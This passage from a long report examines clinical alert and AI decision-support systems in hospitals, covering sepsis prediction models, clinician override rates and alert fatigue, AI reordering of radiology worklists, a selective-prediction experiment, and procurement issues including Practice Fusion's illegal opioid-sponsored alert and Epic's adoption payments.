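| COMPOSER | Nurses deciding whether to call a physician | Mortality predicted from earlier trends | 9.5% died, compared with 11.4% predicted |
| TREWS | Confirmation by a clinician | Alerts not confirmed within three hours | 18.7% lower mortality |

In every row, the score came with people or procedures that could have helped on their own. None of the four studies isolated the model's effect, which would require keeping the workflow the same and varying only the trigger. For example, a hospital could send pharmacists identical notifications, triggered by Epic's model for some patients and by a simple list of abnormal signs for others. Taj and colleagues found only nine prospective studies of AI decision support in general hospital medicine and primary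 care that met their criteria. They concluded that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do about it as on the model's accuracy.

Another limitation of the four sepsis evaluations is that they measured results only in patients who had sepsis. A protocol also affects patients flagged by mistake, who usually make up most of the patients flagged by Epic's model. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the effect on patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. A strong default could save lives among patients with sepsis while harming others whose results were not measured.

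One large study summarised by Taj and colleagues avoids this problem because it counted everyone who triggered an alert, whether or not the alert was right. Its model, the Advance Alert Monitor, scored ward patients at 19 US hospitals every hour for the risk of deterioration from any cause, and remote nurses reviewed the scores. Across 43,949 hospital stays, patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of an alert at hospitals running the programme than at hospitals that had not yet started it, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. The hospitals did not adopt it in random order, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. But the result already includes any deaths that false alarms may have caused among these patients.

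## Ignored alerts and unflagged patients: how inaction becomes the default

An opt-out referral goes ahead if the clinician ignores it, but most alerts have no effect unless someone acts on them. Patients can therefore miss care in two ways. Clinicians may receive so many alerts that they dismiss them by habit, including the few that matter. The software may also show no alert for a patient, or rank the patient low on a list, so nothing prompts the clinician to act. Researchers know far more about dismissed alerts, which the EHR logs, than about patients the software didn't flag.

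### How often clinicians override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Raters in the studies judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate for the patient. Raters within a study mostly agreed, so this spread probably comes from differences between alerts, hospitals and criteria rather than from careless rating.

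Drug interaction alerts in Boston performed relatively well. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already pruned these alerts to reduce false alarms. Clinicians still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The other overrides included alerts about drug pairs that can damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it may not be typical. If it were, clinicians would have wrongly overridden about one alert in five (60% × 32%).

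Alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function did much worse. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, physicians overrode 78% of these alerts, and reviewers judged only 29% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. At those rates, physicians inappropriately overrode more than half of all the kidney alerts.

Other studies report how often clinicians override or act on alerts without judging whether those decisions were appropriate. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that emergency physicians and their colleagues overrode 64% of 102,887 medication alerts. They overrode 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, so they weren't dismissing alerts indiscriminately. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, which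 mostly covers preventive care, found that only 15% of alerts led to any action. Clinicians in that study saw between six and seven alerts per encounter.

Alert logs can understate or overstate how often doctors follow alerts. A doctor may dismiss a pop-up and lower the dose an hour later. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed three studies that measured acceptance both by counting clicks and by searching the chart for later changes. The chart searches found about twice as much acceptance. But *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many physicians changed an order after an alert and then prescribed the same drug again. The reasons clinicians type into alerts are also unreliable. In Boston, reviewers checked 121 appropriate overrides for which the clinician had promised to monitor the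 patient, and found monitoring in only 43 (36%).

### Four seconds an alert

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a finding that interruptive alerts for inpatients at one large academic health system fired 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of staff time. The figures appear to come from *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019), which timed the 75 most common pop-ups at Duke University Health System between June 2015 and November 2016.

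Duke's own table lists 53,103 inpatient alerts and 3,524 minutes, or about 59 hours. The later figures of 53,106 alerts and 71 hours match the result of applying the inpatient share of alerts, 73.6%, to Duke's overall totals of 72,155 alerts and 5,786 minutes. But outpatient alerts took longer than inpatient ones, so applying that share to the minutes overstates inpatient time.

Clinicians spent an average of 4.8 seconds on each alert (71 hours across 53,106 alerts), or 4.0 seconds by Duke's own figures. They closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds. Elias and colleagues point out that some may have recognised a familiar message and made a proper decision in that time, but three seconds is too short to open a chart and check a warning against it.

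Many of the alerts required little thought. About half of the inpatient alerts were prompts to enter missing data, such as a weight for calculating doses, and another 13% concerned billing or documentation. One common reminder was to offer sunglasses to patients with dilated eyes. Only 4% of inpatient alerts were about patient safety, and clinicians kept these open for a median of 5.2 seconds, roughly twice as long as the others.

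The total also looks less alarming per clinician at Duke. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total. The busiest 5% averaged 169 alerts and 13 minutes a month. Elias and colleagues conclude that time is unlikely to be what makes alerts tiring, and that interruption is a better explanation. Their count leaves out nurses, drug interaction alerts and duplicate-drug alerts, so the full burden was greater. The burden also varies a lot between wards. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites another study in which each critical care patient generated about 100 alerts a day.

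### When dismissal makes sense

A clinician can dismiss an alert in four seconds, but checking one takes much longer. As a hypothetical example, suppose a clinician receives 40 alerts in a shift, one in 20 is useful, and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 80 minutes and turn up two useful alerts, while dismissing them all would take less than three minutes.

Two minutes per alert is plausible. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, a primary care doctor estimated spending two to three minutes on each of 60 to 70 alerts a day, a total of two to three and a half hours. Those alerts were mainly inbox messages, which take more reading than a typical pop-up.

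By the earlier rule, the clinician in the example should check an alert only if p × H is greater than k. Here p is 1 in 20 and k is two minutes, so finding a useful alert has to be worth more than 40 minutes of the clinician's time. A warning about a dangerous drug combination may well be worth that, but a reminder to record a patient's weight probably isn't, because other patients need the time. The clinician can't always tell the two apart at a glance, and has to decide whether to check an alert before knowing what it is about.

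A clinician who judges each alert by how useful alerts are on average can therefore dismiss 40 in a row, sensibly each time, and still harm someone. The time saved helps every patient on the ward a little, but the one or two patients whose alerts were right are harmed. Experience won't necessarily correct the habit. If one alert in 20 is useful, a clinician who dismisses ten in a row has a 60% chance of having missed nothing, and may never learn what happened to the patients whose alerts did matter.

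Checking only some alerts does not solve the problem if the clinician picks them at random. Research on alarms in other settings suggests that people tend to respond about as often as an alarm is right, which psychologists call probability matching. In the example, the clinician would check two of the 40 alerts. Each useful alert would then have only a 5% chance of being checked, so the clinician would find one every ten shifts on average.

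A hospital can reduce the time spent checking alerts in ways that a clinician can't. If it removed half of the 38 useless alerts, the remaining 21 would take 42 minutes to check and would still include both useful ones. If it instead showed the relevant laboratory result in each alert, so that a check took 30 seconds, all 40 would take 20 minutes.

### Fatigue or irrelevance

People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, but clinicians may simply be rejecting irrelevant alerts. If that were the only reason, they would accept relevant alerts no matter how many others they received. If fatigue also matters, they should be less likely to accept a relevant alert when it arrives among many others.

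*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per encounter, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

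These are relative reductions, and the first is large enough that adding reminders can lower the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per encounter accepts 20% of them. At the study's rate, acceptance would fall to 14% with four reminders and about 10% with five.

| Reminders per encounter | Acceptance rate | Reminders accepted per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
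| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 49 |

The clinician would accept fewer reminders in total after the hospital added more. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the fall in acceptance. The study can't establish that, because it compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders in the ordinary course of work. Reminders added to an already long list may also be less useful.

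When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first one. Those who kept overriding it may have been tired of seeing it, or they may have had a good reason the first time that still applied.

Some of the study's other results count against fatigue. Clinicians with more patients or more encounters were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders to see whether acceptance faded as the novelty wore off. Acceptance clearly faded for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

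Six reminders is a small sample, and other studies have found that responses fade. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts that invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2.7 million medication alerts from the first 18 months of a new EHR at a large hospital in Seoul. Doctors' override rates were on average about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and rose most among doctors who received the most alerts. The number of alerts also increased after the first year, so it's hard to tell whether doctors overrode more because they had grown used to the alerts or because they were getting more of them.

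Neither explanation fits the kidney alerts well. Over three years, 584 prescribers received 4,120 of them, an average of seven each. Counting every type of medication alert, the system's 1,718 prescribers averaged about 115 in three years, or three a month. A few received far more, but most were hardly overwhelmed. Reviewers disagreed with 71% of the sampled overrides, so by their standards most of those alerts were relevant. Prescribers may have disagreed with the reviewers about how poor kidney function must be before a drug becomes unsafe, or they may have dismissed the warnings out of a habit formed elsewhere.

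The timing of an alert can matter as much as its content. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiac wards in a London hospital. One pop-up asked prescribers to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. They overrode it 14 of the 15 times it appeared during ward rounds, but only 6 of the 19 times it appeared outside them. The question was the same, so irrelevance alone can't explain the difference. On a round, a senior doctor makes the decisions and a junior doctor types the orders, so the senior doctor may never see the alert. The team also moves to the next patient before the junior doctor has time to complete an assessment.

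Ignoring an alert can cause harm in that design, whatever the alert advises. The pop-up appeared for every drug and blocked the order until the prescriber completed the assessment or gave a reason for skipping it. One prescriber told the researchers they had forgotten to select the override while entering a stack of orders, so a patient's potassium replacement was never prescribed.

The evidence suggests that a large share of overrides happen because the alert is irrelevant, and this probably accounts for most overrides of Boston's interaction alerts. Irrelevance doesn't explain why clinicians also override warnings that reviewers consider important, or why the same warning is more effective in the afternoon. The number of alerts and their repetition probably contribute, but "fatigue" is too broad a label if it also covers bad timing and disagreement. The distinction matters in practice because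 removing other alerts won't persuade a clinician who disagrees with a kidney cut-off to accept it.

Almost all of these studies concern alerts that follow fixed rules. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that AI alerts may be more burdensome because models keep updating their predictions and clinicians must verify each one. The paper is an opinion piece that relies on others' research, but the concern is reasonable for a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

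### Fewer alerts and quieter ones

Hospitals can reduce ignored alerts by retiring useless ones, but a lower override rate afterwards is poor evidence that clinicians are paying more attention. Suppose clinicians accept 10 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital retires 50 that nobody ever accepted. The acceptance rate doubles from 10% to 20% even if clinicians behave exactly as before. Ancker and colleagues cite a paediatric hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. Acceptance therefore doubled from 7% to 14%, which could have happened without any change in how pharmacists treated the remaining alerts. To detect a recovery in attention, a hospital would need to count how many useful alerts clinicians act on before and after the change.

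Retiring alerts can still be worthwhile because it spares clinicians pointless interruptions. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) reports that time spent on alerts at one hospital fell from 143 to 65 hours a month. The hospital switched off its early-warning alerts for deteriorating children because staff usually noticed the deterioration first. The hospital says it found no evidence of delays in getting help afterwards.

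These results are self-reported, and the lack of evidence of delays is reassuring only if someone looked hard for them. Alerts fell by 52% and time spent on them by 55%, so the average time per alert went down slightly. This suggests that clinicians did not use the time they saved to study the remaining alerts more carefully, although those alerts may have been clearer and quicker to read.

Hospitals can interrupt doctors less without removing the advice. Instead of pop-ups, a new EHR in Seoul showed messages beneath the prescription as the doctor typed, and removed them if the doctor changed the prescription as advised. Doctors overrode 62% of the messages, which is towards the lower end of published rates and compares well with interruptive alerts elsewhere, though the hospitals, drugs and definitions of an override differ. Each message appeared next to the order it concerned, unlike Vanderbilt's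 suicide-risk icon, which clinicians could easily overlook.

Hussain and colleagues found that prescribers accepted advice least often when it came as a pop-up. Colour-coding alerts by severity, offering shortcuts to a corrected order and requiring a reason for an override did not clearly help. Only fitting the alert to the recipient's role seemed to increase acceptance, for example by sending it to a pharmacist who then advised the prescriber. Just seven studies in this comparison used something other than a pop-up, so the finding is tentative. The finding also fits the irrelevance explanation, since a pharmacist can discard poor alerts before they reach the prescriber.

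A model can do some of this filtering instead. COMPOSER's filter for unfamiliar data, for example, checks whether the model has good grounds for a prediction. A hospital could also train a model to predict which alerts clinicians will dismiss, and hide those alerts. This would work well for reminders that clinicians rightly ignore, but it would be dangerous for the kidney alerts. Clinicians dismissed most of these, usually wrongly, and the model would learn to hide them. A filter should learn from reviewers' judgements about which alerts were useful, not from the override log alone.

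### Scans further down the queue

A patient can also lose out when software changes the order in which staff work. Radiologists usually read scans from a worklist, and a scan can't lead to treatment until someone reads it. The University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tried three ways of deploying the same software for detecting bleeding in the brain on head CT. Radiologists first saw its results in a pop-up widget, then as a mark beside the scan in the worklist. Finally, flagged scans moved up the list automatically.

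Automatic reordering measurably shortened the wait for flagged scans, but the widget and the mark did not. *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* reports a fall from 16 to 12 minutes per positive case with a US bleed-prioritising algorithm, in what appears to be the same study. The hospital used the three forms at different times, so other changes could have affected the waits. The pattern is still plausible, because a radiologist had to notice the widget or the mark and decide to depart from the usual order, but with reordering only had to open the next scan.

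Reordering a queue doesn't create any reading time. Suppose ten scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. The eighth will wait 42 minutes while the seven ahead of it are read. If the software moves it to the front, it saves those 42 minutes, but the seven scans it passes each wait six minutes longer, which also adds up to 42. The ninth and tenth scans wait as long as before, so the total wait is unchanged.

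Moving the flagged scan up is still worthwhile if it is more likely to show a bleed than the scans it passes, assuming each minute of delay harms every patient with a bleed equally. Even a mediocre detector can meet that condition, so reordering can help patients on average. But if the detector missed a bleed in the third scan, that patient now waits 18 minutes instead of the 12 they would have waited without the software.

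Six minutes may not matter much, but a busy worklist keeps receiving new scans. Suppose an unflagged scan has B minutes of reading ahead of it, and newly arriving flagged scans take up a share f of the radiologist's time. If every new flagged scan goes ahead of it, the wait becomes

B / (1 − f)

An unflagged scan with 60 minutes of reading ahead of it waits 75 minutes if flagged scans take up a fifth of the radiologist's time, and 120 minutes if they take up half. False positives lengthen the wait as much as real bleeds do, so lowering the detector's threshold to miss fewer bleeds also lengthens the wait for those it still misses.

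Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) raised this problem in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, which simulated a German university hospital's chest X-ray queue. *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* describes a German simulation, apparently the same one, in which reordering cut the time to report critical findings from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50. But X-rays with critical findings that the AI missed went to the end of the list, and Baltruschat and colleagues describe the resulting waits as extremely and dangerously long. They also examined a way to counteract this. A simple safeguard would be to cap how long any scan can wait, regardless of how the software ranks it. This would protect patients whose findings the AI missed, but flagged patients would lose some of the benefit.

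The benefit of reordering also depends on how long scans would otherwise wait. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) compared 1,829 head CTs that software had flagged for bleeding with 6,894 unflagged ones at the University of Chicago. Radiologists opened flagged and unflagged emergency scans after similar delays. Emergency scans usually have priority already, so the software can do little to shorten their wait.

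Prioritization can save much more time on routine scans. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes software used for three months at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, that upgraded head CTs from "routine" to "stat" if it detected a bleed. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports that one hospital deployment, probably this one, cut the median time to detect a bleed from 512 minutes to 19. That saved more than eight hours, compared with four minutes for the US algorithm that cut waits from 16 minutes to 12. An undetected bleed on a routine scan is also the most dangerous kind to leave at the back of a queue, because the clinician who ordered the scan did not consider it urgent.

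### When the software withholds an answer

A radiologist still eventually reads an unflagged scan, but a ward patient whose score stays below the threshold may never prompt anyone to look. Clinicians can also mistake the absence of an alert for a sign that the patient is safe. At Michigan, version 1 of Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians usually can't tell whether there is no alert because the risk score was low, a laboratory result is missing, an exclusion applies, or an earlier alert has silenced later ones.

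Explicit reassurance can also mislead clinicians. At Penda, physicians found treatment errors in about a third of the visits that ended with a green tick. The tick means only that the model detected no problems in what the clinician had typed.

Designers sometimes propose that software should display a notice when it has no advice to give, an approach called selective prediction. Simulations of it usually assume that clinicians who get no advice will decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

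Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one randomly assigned group saw the AI's score for every condition. The second group saw most of the scores, but where the AI was wrong, the screen showed "the model defers to you" instead. Before starting, clinicians in this group had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

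The results below cover the conditions for which the software would withhold its score.

| | No AI | Wrong AI score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferring eliminated almost all the extra needless treatment that the wrong scores had caused, but it did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians left out 31 of every 100 needed treatments when they worked without AI and 42 when the AI deferred, a statistically significant increase. They left out about as many when the AI gave them a wrong score. Especially for pneumonia, a missed antibiotic may do more harm than a needless one, so overall accuracy can make deferral look better than it is.

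Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. The other is that the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia might settle on heart failure and stop looking. The second explanation would not apply to a tool that makes only one prediction, such as a sepsis score.

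The software in the experiment deferred more accurately than any real system could, because the researchers used the patients' confirmed diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld every wrong score, along with a few correct ones so that the process was not perfect. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would show some wrong scores and withhold more correct ones. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, with no patient in front of them and only a few minutes to get used to the tool.

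Practice with decision support may help. Among clinicians who had used it before, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points when the AI deferred, compared with 13 points among those who had not. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians and men, so experience may not be the reason. A hospital could test whether practice helps by giving staff cases in which the AI defers and the patient turns out to be seriously ill. It could also change the message to "No prediction for pneumonia: assess separately", which would tell clinicians what they still need to do. The experiment did not test that wording, and it might not work any better.

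## What procurement fixes: vendors, contracts and payments

A hospital can reword a message such as "the model defers to you" only if its software lets it edit the text. That depends on what the hospital bought, often under a contract for the whole EHR signed years before anyone there had considered a particular model. The contract also affects what the hospital can find out about the model and who pays if a patient is harmed.

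### What the vendor fixes and what the hospital sets

The table shows who usually controls what when a hospital uses a model supplied with its EHR, based on the Epic deployments described so far. Other vendors may divide control differently.

| Part of the system | The vendor decides | The hospital decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which data it uses, how it calculates risk and what counts as a case | Whether to switch it on and, for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, whether to retrain it on local records |
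| Score | The scale and a recommended threshold | The threshold in use |
| Display | Which types of alert the EHR offers | Which type to use, what it says and who receives it |
| Response | The tools for attaching orders, asking for reasons and silencing repeats | Which orders to attach, which reasons to offer and how long the silence lasts |
| Protocol | Nothing | What staff must do after a flag |

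Most of the settings that make a flag hard to refuse are in the right-hand column, so a hospital can rarely blame its vendor for them. But hospitals may keep the settings the vendor supplies. Epic provides a starting configuration called the Foundation System and keeps adding to it. For example, the Epic news page that features Siwicki's interview also announces new Foundation settings for recording conversations with families about reading. The Foundation System is a default for the hospital, just as a pre-selected order is a default for a doctor. Changing it takes analysts' time, and hospitals may follow the vendor's advice instead, as the Houston emergency departments did with Epic's recommended threshold.

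Epic has said publicly that hospitals have to do this work. When the Michigan study appeared, the company told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning" that organisations need to do before deployment. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic later began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it in care.

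This is sensible advice, but a hospital can't test a system properly without the relevant records. In Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*, Shah, a lawyer who advises hospitals, warns that developers often hold the system logs and performance data that would explain a model's failure. A hospital that wants to investigate its own alerts needs a contractual right to these records, whatever federal rules require vendors to disclose about a model's design.

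A hospital may also acquire AI without deciding to buy it. The law firm Buchalter (2026) warns that vendors often add AI through updates covered by existing agreements, many of which renew automatically. Unless the hospital gives notice in time, it may lose the chance to renegotiate terms written before the software contained any AI.

### How many hospitals buy models, and how many test them

The national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of US hospitals, which the chief information officer usually answers. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses two years of the survey for the federal health IT office. The most recent results are in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The 2023 figures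 on where models came from are from a *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive AI | 66% | 71% | 69% |
| Users with models from their EHR vendor | Nearly 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Users with models from other companies | 59% | 52% | 68% |
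| Users with models they developed themselves | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| Users that tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% | Not reported |
| Users that tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% | Not reported |

The apparent dip in use in 2025 may come from changes in how use was measured. The earlier figures count only AI integrated with the EHR and leave out hospitals that answered "don't know". The 2025 figure includes AI outside the EHR and counts "don't know" as non-use. Only 57% of hospitals reported EHR-integrated predictive AI that year, but these changes make it unclear whether use rose or fell.

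Estimates of how many hospitals test their models also differ. Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals using models tested them locally for accuracy in 2023 and 44% for bias, while Chang and colleagues' headline figures for the same year are 80% and 73%. The higher figures are probably due to counting hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models. They rose to 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias in 2024.

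Few of the remaining hospitals said they did no testing. In 2024, 15% of hospitals using models did not know whether anyone had tested them for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. This is a poor sign because the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's IT. The survey asked about models, not alerts, so a hospital could truthfully report that it had tested a model's accuracy without counting how many alerts each nurse would receive. The figures therefore probably overstate how many hospitals test what clinicians see.

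A hospital's choice of EHR is closely linked to whether it uses AI. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with the market-leading EHR used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Richwine and colleagues, who identify the market leader as Epic, found that its customers were still 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI in 2025 after they adjusted for hospital size, finances and other differences.

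How hospitals use predictive AI also varies with where they get their models. In 2024, 53% of hospitals with models from their EHR vendor used predictive AI to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those with models only from other sources. A treatment recommendation is closer to a directive than a risk score is. However, the 2025 survey's example of this use was finding similar patients and their outcomes, which leaves the clinician to draw the conclusion.

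### Practice Fusion's pain alert

Vendors also decide who else can influence an alert. Practice Fusion gave doctors' offices its EHR for free and earned money partly by creating alerts for drug companies. In 2020 it admitted taking an illegal payment from an opioid maker for an alert meant to increase prescriptions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true, calls the drug maker "Pharma Co. X". Zimmerman's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* identifies it as Purdue Pharma.

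The two companies began talking in 2013. They discussed using the EHR to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but dropped the idea. By 2015, the drug company was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and those taking immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than the extended-release kind but less profitable.

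Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person. The contract, which took effect in March 2016, was worth $959,700, including $144,600 for a study of past data. The companies agreed in the contract to follow national guidelines and not to encourage use of the drug maker's own products.

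The result was three prompts. One encouraged the clinician to record a pain score. Another suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had chronic pain or had scored at least 4 out of 10 twice in three months. The last called for a follow-up plan and offered a drop-down menu of nine options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and referral to a specialist. The menu gave "Opioid therapy" the same prominence as the other options and named extended-release drugs in brackets. The drug company's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to be included. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of prescribing them, approved the change.

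While the companies were designing the alert, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines advising doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and to start with immediate-release drugs if they prescribed opioids. Staff at both companies read the guidelines but left these recommendations out of the alert.

This alert put little pressure on doctors, judged by the three questions used earlier to tell directives from defaults. No opioid was prescribed if the doctor did nothing, and choosing physical therapy took no more effort than choosing an opioid. The alert influenced doctors through which patients triggered the prompts, how often the prompts drew attention to pain and what the menu included. A hospital that checked only for hard stops and pre-selected orders would therefore have found nothing wrong.

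The alert could also pay for itself by changing very few decisions. In its first five months, it appeared during visits by 7.5 million patients. The 2,777 patients in the sales estimate are about 4 in every 10,000 of these, too few for any one doctor to notice a change in their own prescribing.

The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and fired about 230 million times. Clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The Justice Department treats this as evidence that the alert produced extra prescriptions, but the comparison alone doesn't establish that, because clinicians with more patients in pain would have received more alerts. At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion showed the drug company an analysis in which extended-release opioids were the treatment least often followed by lower pain scores. A lawyer for the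 drug company suggested at the meeting that the programme be paused, but it continued for more than two years.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* divides into over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and false claims about the software's capabilities. Prosecutors alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for who received them and sometimes drafted their wording. The company admitted only the opioid scheme, so the claims about the other 13 alerts remain allegations.

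The case shows that a doctor may be unable to tell a sponsored alert from an independent one, since both appear in the same place and refer to guidelines. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking the vendor to disclose who paid for each alert and who approved its content. The case involved rule-based alerts in doctors' offices, and the department described it as the first criminal action against an EHR vendor. It doesn't suggest that hospital vendors commonly sell influence over their alerts.

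### Epic's rewards for adoption

Payments from a vendor can also influence whether a hospital adopts a model. In July 2021, STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments came through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017 and also rewarded other technical upgrades. Glenn Cohen, who directs a health law centre at Harvard, told STAT that high adoption rates mean less if the vendor is paying for adoption.

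Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that it did not charge for its sepsis model. Hospitals that joined had to use a model for early prediction of sepsis, but it could be another vendor's or their own.

That reply weakens the accusation that Epic was paying hospitals to use its own algorithm. But a hospital that needed a sepsis model to qualify could switch on Epic's for free, while using another meant buying, building or connecting it. Epic also rewarded hospitals for having a model, and nothing in its reply suggests that they had to show that their patients did better. If they didn't, a hospital that tested the model and found it unhelpful would still have had a financial reason to leave it on.

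The arrangement differs from Practice Fusion's because the money went to the hospitals and no drug maker was paying to promote a treatment. STAT's account also contains no evidence that payments affected thresholds or protocols. Still, its finding helps explain how a model could spread to hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers had tested it widely. The Michigan researchers, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, attributed the spread to easy integration and loose federal regulation.

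### Hold-harmless clauses

In a "hold harmless" clause, the buyer promises not to hold the vendor responsible for harm connected with its product. Ross Koppel and David Kreda criticised these clauses in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2009. According to Penn Medicine's summary of their argument, vendors relied on a legal doctrine that treats clinicians as "learned intermediaries", trained professionals who stand between a product and the patient and can catch its mistakes.

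Koppel and Kreda objected that clinicians can't foresee some software errors, such as confusing kilograms with pounds when calculating doses or wrongly removing warnings about fatal drug allergies. They also found that most contracts barred hospitals from disclosing faults, even to other customers with the same product. Such a ban makes it harder for a hospital to learn whether an alert its staff distrust has failed elsewhere. Koppel and Kreda accepted that vendors should not be liable when users misuse a product or when nobody could have known the relevant medical facts.

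The American Medical Informatics Association soon took a similar view. In *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts*, Aller and Weiner (2011) reported that the association's position paper called the clauses unethical. Goodman, Berner and colleagues wrote that paper, *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors*. They included people from GE Healthcare and Siemens as well as universities, so the criticism did not come only from the vendors' customers.

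The learned-intermediary argument is strongest when a clinician can recognise a mistake and is free to act on it. Hart recognised that fluids might be dangerous, but the protocol and his supervisor made it hard for him to act. A vendor could fairly reply that it supplied only a flag and that the hospital added the rest. Both the vendor's argument and the hospital's assurance that AI only supports judgement depend on the clinician to catch the error, even though the clinician controls neither the model nor the protocol.

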